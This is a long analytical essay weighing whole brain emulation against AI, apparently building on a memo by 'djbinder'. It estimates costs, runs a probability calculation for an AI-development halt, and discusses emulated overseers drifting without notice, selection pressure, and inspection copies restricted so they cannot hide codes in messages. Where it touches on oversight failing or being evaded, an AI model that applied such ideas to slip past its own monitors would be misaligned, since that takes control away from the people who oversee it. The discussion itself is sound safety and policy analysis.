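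The other version ignores the brain's internal activity and trains a model on what the emulated person says and does. An hour of continuous talking contains about 9,000 words, far less data than 310 trillion spikes. Collecting enough examples of how the person responds over a few seconds might be affordable, since many copies could each run briefly from different starting states. A million ten-second examples would cost about $110 million at human speed. djbinder guesses that this short-term distillation wouldn't cost much compared with making the emulation.

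Long-term behaviour is much harder to capture. To learn how someone's beliefs change over a year, the smaller model needs examples of that person living through a year. Running an emulation through that year at three times human speed would take four months and cost about $117 million. Twenty years would take nearly seven years and cost $2.3 billion, and extra copies wouldn't shorten the wait, because each year depends on the ones before it. Somebody would also have to live through those years to provide the data, which djbinder considers a possible moral problem. djbinder could not work out how much cheaper distillation would make emulations, and doubts that it could reproduce long-term behaviour in any reasonable time.

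### Cheaper, or the same person?

A faithful emulation reproduces the brain's inefficiencies along with its abilities, and djbinder lists several of them. Evolution had to build the brain from living cells with a limited supply of energy. The brain can learn only in ways that its chemistry and slow nerve fibres allow, and much of its work has nothing to do with abstract thought. It also has an enormous number of adjustable connections, or synapses, relative to its experience. A 32-year-old has lived for about a billion seconds, so 170 trillion synapses come to about 170,000 for every second of life.

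Compression could remove some of this waste, but also part of the person. A model trained on behaviour might talk exactly like the original for an afternoon but, like the language model trained on a diary, could only guess about a childhood holiday that never came up in training. This hardly matters to an employer who wants a good contract lawyer, but that employer could train an AI on contract law and would have no reason to start from a brain. Losing the memory of that holiday, or slightly changing how the person forms opinions, might matter a great deal to someone hoping to survive as software or to a government that wants a particular trusted person.

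Optimists answer that most biological detail has nothing to do with thought. There is some evidence for this, since people who have lost large amounts of brain tissue to injury or surgery can often still think and speak. Carlsmith's estimate that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would probably be enough to match the brain's performance also implies that a much smaller program could do the same work. The enormous number of synapses for each second of experience may support the optimists too, because experience can't have set each synapse separately. By Sandberg and Bostrom's upper estimate, a record of a lifetime's experiences and actions would fit on about 310 chips. If a person were that record plus machinery common to all humans, a compact version might cost around $600 an hour, plus the cost of the common machinery.

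The evidence from brain damage is mostly about whether people can still think, not whether they still learn and feel as they did. Small chemical changes can affect learning and feeling. Sedatives such as benzodiazepines impair memory formation, and changing a single amino acid in the enzyme COMT measurably affects how people think. djbinder concludes that the rules for how neurons fire are fairly robust, but the rules for how they learn are sensitive. If that is right, engineers may be able to simplify how emulated neurons fire, but they would have to be much more careful with learning, which accounts for about half the storage before any pruning.

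Even if the optimists are right about all of this, emulations might not keep up with AI systems. An emulation compressed to Carlsmith's figure would need perhaps 1 to 15 chips for its arithmetic and more for memory, about as many as a large AI model uses now. It would cost about as much as an AI and think as well as a human. AI systems that had already passed human ability would still be ahead, and their developers could keep improving them.

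### Improving an emulated brain

Chalmers calls a method of producing human-level minds "extendible" if its users can easily improve it to produce more intelligent minds. Machine learning probably is extendible, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Emulation isn't obviously extendible, because making an already accurate emulation more accurate doesn't make the person cleverer. Chalmers suggests other ways to increase intelligence, such as running emulations on faster hardware, grouping them in large clusters or modifying the emulated brains. He also thinks that even ordinary emulations might help researchers find an extendible method.

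The easiest improvement would be to add tools. An emulated person could look things up, take notes and use AI assistants through a virtual screen, much as a biological person does. At five times human speed, someone who normally reads 250 words a minute would read 1,250. That would help with the shortage of code reviewers at companies like Anthropic, but hiring five more reviewers would cost $1,000 an hour, and the emulation costs $40,000.

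A direct link would send information to the brain model without using its eyes. Software can add a connection to any neuron, which a surgeon can't. But the brain would still have to learn what the new signals meant, which Sotala and Valpola think could take months or years. Extra memory would have the same problem. An emulated person could search a database immediately, but for a stored fact to come to mind unprompted, as a real memory does, it would have to be connected to everything that ought to trigger it.

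Editing the brain model itself would be the most powerful method and the most dangerous. Unlike doctors treating a living patient, researchers could record every neuron, switch any of them off, and restore a saved copy if the change went badly. But they would be editing an adult brain whose parts had spent decades adapting to one another. A larger cortex would be of little use until its new neurons had learned something. Raising an edited brain from infancy to 18 would take six years at three times human speed and cost about $2.1 billion.

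Emulated brains would be harder to improve than AI models mainly because developers would be less free to change them. Having evolved is only part of the difficulty, since nobody designed the connections inside an AI model either. Developers train a model by calculating how each weight should change to reduce its errors, and repeat this over huge amounts of text. If a new design works better, they throw the old weights away. Engineers might find a way to train an emulated brain similarly, but each weight they changed would be one of the person's synapses. djbinder thinks making someone much smarter would be a far larger intervention than the drugs that already alter personality, and that its effects would probably be harder to interpret than those of changing an AI system whose architecture the developers control.

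The philosopher Nick Bostrom expects fully synthetic AI to overtake emulations even if emulations come first, because it would be more efficient, according to AISafety.info's *What safety problems are associated with whole brain emulation?* The world would then go through two risky transitions instead of one. However, an AI built from an emulation might inherit human motives, which would make it easier to align with human interests. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, has argued that emulations are probably safer than other AI, though unlikely to arrive in time. Neither Bostrom nor Yudkowsky claims that emulations would be more capable. An owner who cared only about performance would switch to synthetic AI as soon as it was better, unless someone prevented it.

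### If AI development stops

If governments halted AI development, emulations would compete only with biological people and whatever AI the halt still allowed. djbinder considers this the strongest case for emulation research. Copies of trusted people could work on making AI safe while nobody was building anything more capable, and researchers could try to improve an emulation gradually without being overtaken.

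A halt might also make emulations cheaper. If companies could no longer train new models, many of their chips might stand idle, and the price of using them could fall towards the cost of electricity. An H100 draws about a kilowatt, including its share of cooling and other equipment. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, 20,000 of them would cost $2,000 an hour, or $400 per subjective hour at five times human speed, which is only twice the pay of a skilled human. But anyone with 20,000 working chips could also train a powerful AI, so a government serious about the halt might want to switch them off.

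Slowing AI development would help emulations less than stopping it would. If only AGI can build an emulation quickly, a slowdown that delays AGI also delays the emulation. The best time to halt AI for emulation would be just after it became capable enough to do emulation research and just before it became too dangerous to use, and the halt would have to last at least a year.

djbinder thinks this combination is unlikely. The memo gives a 10% chance that emulations would be useful in principle, meaning that copies of trusted people would make the world safer in a way that nothing cheaper could. If they would, it gives a further 10% chance that world politics would permit a halt. Together these make a 1% chance.

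djbinder then asks what $100 million of research would add by bringing the first emulation forward by about nine days, or 0.3 months. This helps only if the halt would otherwise have collapsed during those nine days. Suppose the halt has the same chance h of collapsing each month, and building an emulation takes T months. Arriving Δ months sooner then makes the difference with a probability of about hΔe^(−hT). This is greatest when h = 1/T, where it equals Δ ÷ (eT). With T at 12 months, that is 0.3 ÷ (2.718 × 12), or 0.9%. The timing is unlikely to be so convenient, so djbinder reduces it to 0.3%.

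For the last input, djbinder assumes that emulations arriving in time would cut the risk of an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, by 10 percentage points. Multiplying 0.3% by 1% and by 10 percentage points gives a risk reduction of three in a million for $100 million. The first $10 million would reduce the risk five times as much per dollar.

The multiplication is right, but the result depends mostly on the two 10% guesses. Raising both to 50% would make it 25 times larger, or 75 in a million. The calculation also assumes that AGI does most of the work of building an emulation. If the halt came before AGI, that work might take 30 years, and research done now would be much less likely to become obsolete. But the halt would also have to last much longer. If $100 million saved one year out of the 30, the same formula would give at most 1.2%, close to djbinder's best case. So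 an earlier halt doesn't change the result much unless the money would save several years.

Some people who write about AI risk give this case more weight. They would most like a halt, but they prefer uploads to superintelligence produced by machine learning, and they want research on uploading to continue while others campaign for the halt. They argue that an upload would at least start with human values, and that a halt may be hard to maintain if it never leads to anything safer. Their critics reply that an upload with far more power than anyone else could still cause a catastrophe, and would gain a few years at best.

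A halt to AI development looked unlikely in September 2026. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reported that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI had both urged slower development, and that President Trump had called fears about AI "a hoax" and rejected new rules. The two executives were asking for a slowdown rather than a halt, so AI would keep improving even if they got it.

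Emulation research might also make a halt harder to maintain. In the discussion of *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, one participant who wants to delay AGI for as long as possible also opposes any neuroscience that would reveal much about how human intelligence works. Nobody can copy the brain's methods because nobody understands them. A successful emulation project would probably reveal those methods, and a small group that wanted to break the halt could then use them to build an AI with far fewer chips than an emulation needs.

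## Would copied and accelerated people stay sane, trustworthy and free?

An accurate emulation would probably start out about as sane and trustworthy as its original, but nobody knows how long that would last. No emulation exists, so the evidence comes from how drugs, sleep loss and isolation affect ordinary people. If emulated people were kept free, their owners would lose much of the benefit of copying, because many of the savings come from resetting and deleting copies at will.

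This matters because the main reason to use costly emulations to oversee AI is their human values and trusted judgement. The work could require many copies for several years. If their values or judgement failed before the work was done, the extra money would be wasted.

### Errors that act like a drug

The learning rules are the part of an emulation that researchers are most likely to get wrong. djbinder expects small errors in them to act like long-term medication. Friends would still recognise the person, but the person would learn, feel and react differently. As evidence, djbinder cites SSRIs (common antidepressants), which alter how people process emotions, and sleep loss, which badly impairs the storage of new memories. A larger error might put an emulation into a state no living brain can reach, and djbinder thinks the result could easily be someone effectively drunk or insane.

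The evidence supports the milder prediction better than the extreme one. Millions of people take SSRIs and hold responsible jobs, and the variants of the COMT enzyme that djbinder also cites are common in healthy people. But a patient can stop taking a drug, while a faulty rule would act on every synapse of the affected type for as long as the emulation ran. If an error made some synapses 0.1% stronger each subjective day, they would be 44% too strong after a subjective year, unless the emulation also reproduced the processes that keep real synapses in balance. At five times human speed, that year would take about ten weeks.

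A short interview would not reveal slow drift. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net-harmful by default* describes an emulation that behaves just like a human for 30 seconds and then gradually becomes more alien, because engineers have filled gaps in its learning rules with machine learning. Emulations of different people would probably share most of these rules, so overseers copied from ten people might all drift in the same direction without noticing.

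### Company and long lives

An overseer who worked for a year at five times human speed would live through five years while friends and family lived through one. Long solitary confinement often leaves prisoners anxious, depressed or confused, which is good evidence that people need company. It is weaker evidence about emulations, who could keep each other company. But ten emulated colleagues would need 200,000 H100s, so early groups would be small, and some members might be copies of each other. We can only guess whether such a group would stay sensible for years.

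io9's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?* reports a talk in which Anders Sandberg asked whether emulations should have a right to run in real time, so that they could take part in ordinary society. An emulation that used this right would be less lonely, but would give up its speed.

Robin Hanson argues that minds become less flexible with experience, much as old software becomes harder to change, so fast emulations would eventually have to retire. Older people tend to be worse at unfamiliar problems, even as their knowledge grows. But nobody knows how much of this comes from ageing cells, which an emulation need not reproduce, and how much from experience itself. Predictions about how a mind would fare over two centuries are guesses, because nobody has lived that long.

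*AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) makes a similar assumption in a thought experiment about an emulation called Emma, whose performance falls sharply if she runs for more than a hundred subjective years without a reset. A subjective century would take 20 years at five times human speed, so the first emulations would not face this problem soon, but it would take five weeks at a thousand times human speed.

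Restoring an emulated person from an earlier saved state would undo both drift and rigidity, but it would also erase any memories formed since. An overseer restored every day from a state saved in January would not remember how an AI system had behaved in June, and would have to rely on notes.

### What selection would favour

Owners would decide which emulations to copy, and many would choose people who worked hard and did as they were told. Shulman shows why emulated people might help make their own copies more self-sacrificing. Suppose a woman cares only about her future selves and makes two copies of herself. She cares equally about both, so she wants each to care as much about the other as about itself. This gives her a selfish reason to train or edit them until they would die for each other.

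If emulations could copy themselves freely, selection might favour ambition instead. Suppose one emulation in a hundred wants as many copies as possible and doubles its numbers every year, while the others make none. After ten years, the ambitious ones would outnumber the rest by about ten to one.

Competition could also encourage dangerous edits. Shulman expects owners to adopt changes that raise productivity even at some risk of insanity or altered values, because owners who refused might no longer be able to afford hardware. Eventually the population might retain nothing that earlier humans or emulations would have valued. Selecting for intelligence has a similar problem, since a researcher can easily measure test scores but might not notice that the best scorers had become less kind.

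This concern has a sound basis, because selection works on any population whose members vary and pass on their traits. How quickly selection would change emulated people is conjecture, but the effect would be strongest if hardware were cheap and anyone could make copies. While the world could run only a few thousand emulations, their operators' choices would matter more than competition. Shulman suggests using that early period to select, test and train benevolent emulations.

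### Power through copies

Rulers have always depended on other people, who can refuse orders, leak secrets or resign. A ruler who could fill every important post with copies of one loyal person would depend on others much less. At the extreme, Shulman imagines a government with a separate copy to watch each of the country's other residents. In a country of ten million people, running these copies would take 200 billion H100s, 2,000 times the projected world stock at the end of 2027.

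A few hundred copies in charge of weapons or computer networks would be a more immediate danger. Powerful AI systems could do those jobs more cheaply, so emulations would add most to the danger if governments had halted AI development. Whoever controlled the emulations would then have few rivals.

Shulman weighs this danger against another that the philosopher Nick Bostrom described, in which unrestrained competition between emulations gradually eliminates happiness, humour and conscious experience. Loyal groups of copies would make it easier to create a single worldwide authority, which could prevent that competition but could also impose bad values permanently. Shulman's proposed inspection teams are meant to enforce treaties so that rival groups can share power. The inspectors would run inside a program that every side could read, and could send only short public messages, so that they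 could not hide codes in them.

Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, argue that the danger depends largely on computer security. Emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can protect their processing time from theft, but is more likely to destabilise international politics if attackers can easily steal it. A stolen emulation would be difficult to run in secret on present hardware, because the 20,000 H100s it would need draw about 20 megawatts, though a thief could keep the file until chips improved.

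They also think emulation would be safer if it arrived sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. With less confidence, they suggest scanning brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, so that there are more emulations at the start, which might prevent one person's copies from dominating. They tentatively favour open research and free software, but warn that openness could make matters worse if the computers can't be made secure. If AGI builds the first emulation, emulation is unlikely to arrive gradually, because there may already be enough chips for thousands of copies.

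Copying would also make voting rights hard to assign. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) considers digital minds whose claims to resources and influence could be stronger than any human's. If every copy had a vote, whoever could afford the most copies could win elections, but denying all copies the vote would leave emulated people with no say in the laws that governed them. A family of copies could share a single vote, but members who had lived apart for years might disagree about how to use it.

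### Are emulated people easier to trust than AI?

Supporters of emulation point out that a kind, careful person's emulation should begin kind and careful, and that people who knew the original can describe how that person behaved over decades. An AI system has no such history, and its developers only partly understand the values it has learned. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net-harmful by default* accepts that a true emulation would be "aligned or mostly-aligned", with goals that largely fit human values. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, Salamon presents work with Shulman suggesting that emulation might help people build safe AI, although a world with emulations would not be a stable end state.

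djbinder doubts that emulations would be more trustworthy. Developers can examine the internal workings of a language model much more easily than those of a human brain, and will have put far more effort into designing and testing it. Humans aren't always trustworthy, and even a perfect emulation would face situations that no human has experienced.

Researchers could record every neuron in an emulation, which weakens the argument about examining AI. They would still need ways to interpret the recordings, but their methods for interpreting AI models are incomplete too.

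The argument about unfamiliar situations is stronger. People behave well partly because others can stop them. A judge's good record under appeal courts and a free press is weak evidence of how she would behave with 500 copies of herself that nobody could switch off. Power might corrupt her, or she might damage her own values while trying to become more intelligent.

Researchers could use the repeated tests that Shulman proposed to offer one saved state of an emulated person a thousand different temptations, though each test would mean deceiving that person. The tests would not reproduce the effects of holding power for years, but they would still provide better evidence than anyone has about a human leader.

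A less ambitious proposal is to study one emulation as an example of human values, then use the findings to design AI. This would need much less hardware. djbinder replies that language models have already learned a lot about human values from people's writing, and that researchers can interview people instead of killing someone to emulate them. If values differ widely, one person's brain would also be a poor guide to other people's values.

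### The moral limits on using copies

If a copy is a person, its owner needs a good reason to pause, reset, edit or delete it. Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, proposes a "principle of analogy" for judging how to treat virtual animals. In a talk reported by io9, he suggested assuming that an emulation could have the same mental processes as whatever it emulates, and proposed giving virtual mice virtual painkillers. The same precaution would rule out treating a human emulation in most ways that would be wrong for a biological human.

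Bradley and Saad argue that the moral case doesn't require certainty about consciousness. They think it would be unreasonable to assign less than a 1% chance that Emma's interests matter as much as an ordinary human's. In their story, a company spends about 10 million subjective years modifying her goals before it lets customers use her. Even at a 1% chance, that would amount to 100,000 expected years of mistreating a person. Doing this in two years at five times human speed would require 20 billion H100s, but the argument would still apply to much smaller projects.

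The company erases Emma's memory when she makes choices it dislikes. It deceives her into believing she has escaped, and uses fear to stop unwanted thoughts. Bradley and Saad identify ten wrongs in her treatment, including destruction, brainwashing, confinement and unpaid labour. They also consider several ways to avoid or justify these wrongs:

- Backups might save her from permanent destruction, but somebody would have to decide when to make them and ensure that nobody eventually deleted them.
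- Payment would not make her work fair if she could neither refuse it nor look for another job.
- Giving her pleasure would not erase earlier wrongs, just as supporting a colleague's pay rise doesn't excuse stealing $1,000 from her.
- Her consent would mean little if the company had shaped her wishes to obtain it, and it could not be informed while the company was deceiving her.

People who volunteer to be uploaded would be in a better position than Emma because they could read the conditions before the scan. Emma is a blend of thousands of brains and had no chance to agree beforehand. But volunteers can change their minds, and those in medical trials normally have the right to withdraw. If an emulated overseer could refuse to be tested or reset, governments would lose some of the safeguards that might have persuaded them to trust it.

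The law would have to decide whether an emulation was a person or its owner's property. The io9 article proposes rights to privacy, to decide whether to be copied, and not to be shut down, edited or experimented on without consent. The philosopher Bartlomiej Chomanski argues that emulations' vulnerability has received too little attention. Anyone who controlled the machine would control every part of the emulated person's life, and a thief could torture copies without the original ever finding out.

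Even well-meant protections could be expensive. BioEdge quotes Sandberg's warning that if doctors may not end the life of a biological patient, the same rule would protect an emulation with an equivalent illness. Researchers might then have to support many damaged emulations with no realistic hope of a cure. Each would cost $350 million a year to run, while storing its file would cost about $480,000. It would therefore matter a great deal whether a long pause harms someone who doesn't experience it.

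### A copy made for one afternoon

Suppose an emulated auditor agrees at one o'clock to let her employer copy her to review a report. The copy wakes on a second machine with all the auditor's memories. It works at human speed for four hours, at a cost of $160,000, and finishes at five, while the auditor does something else. The two sets of memories can't be merged, so the employer has three options.

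| What happens to the copy at five o'clock | Cost | What the copy loses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The employer deletes it | Almost nothing | An afternoon or a life, depending on one's view of survival |
| The employer pauses and stores it | Up to $40,000 a month | Time with other people, and possibly its future if nobody restarts it |
| It continues at human speed | $29 million a month | Nothing |

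In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg says emulations could have "partial deaths" that seem less bad than ordinary ones. He imagines an emulation that dies and is restored from a backup, losing only its most recent memories. If every running copy is a separate person, the auditor's copy loses more than that. Someone with her own plans for the evening dies at five, even though the auditor still has everything they shared before one o'clock.

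Switching off the copy may be wrong even if the auditor survives. *Value of a Computational Process?* describes a hypothetical emulated person who has cut off all contact with the world and enjoys the solitude. Switching that person off seems wrong, even though nobody else would notice. The copy's experiences might matter for the same reason, whatever the auditor is doing.

The auditor's agreement helps, but the copy might feel differently when it is due to be deleted. If the law let it refuse deletion and go on living, the employer would have to budget for that. Running the copy for another 40 subjective years at three times human speed would cost $4.7 billion at present prices. If one copy in a hundred refused, this would add an average of $47 million to the cost of each $160,000 job.

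Storing the copy until computing became cheaper would cost less. The copy would differ from the auditor by only an afternoon's changes, so the employer might need to store only those. But after a year, an employer who made ten such copies every day would have 3,650 people waiting to resume their lives.

The employer could avoid these obligations by asking the auditor to review the report herself, but would then gain nothing from copying. It could also copy her and not tell the copies what would happen to them. In Bradley and Saad's story, Emma does many office tasks best when she believes she has just woken from a nap after a pleasant holiday. An honest employer would have to tell the copy at one o'clock what was planned for it at five, and might get a worse review.
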